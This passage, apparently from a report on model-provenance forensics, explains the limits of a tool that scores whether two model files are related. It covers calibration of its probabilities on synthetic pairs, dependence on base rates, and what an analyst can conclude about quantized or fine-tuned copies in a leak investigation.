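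An analyst also can't treat a 0.94 printed by the tool as a 94% chance that two models are related. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the tool's probabilities to synthetic pairs and say that the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact values, because 13 real positives are too few to check those values. The probabilities also depend on the share of related pairs in the data used to fit them, and that share may be very different among the suspects in a leak investigation.

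An analyst who can't answer one question about a file may still be able to answer others. For a 4-bit file with a PCS of 0.998, an analyst can name the base model with high confidence and add that the file may be either a rounded copy or a light fine-tune. If the only suspected source is a private model that its developer won't let anyone examine, the analyst can still report the family, but has no basis for estimating the probability of a particular version.
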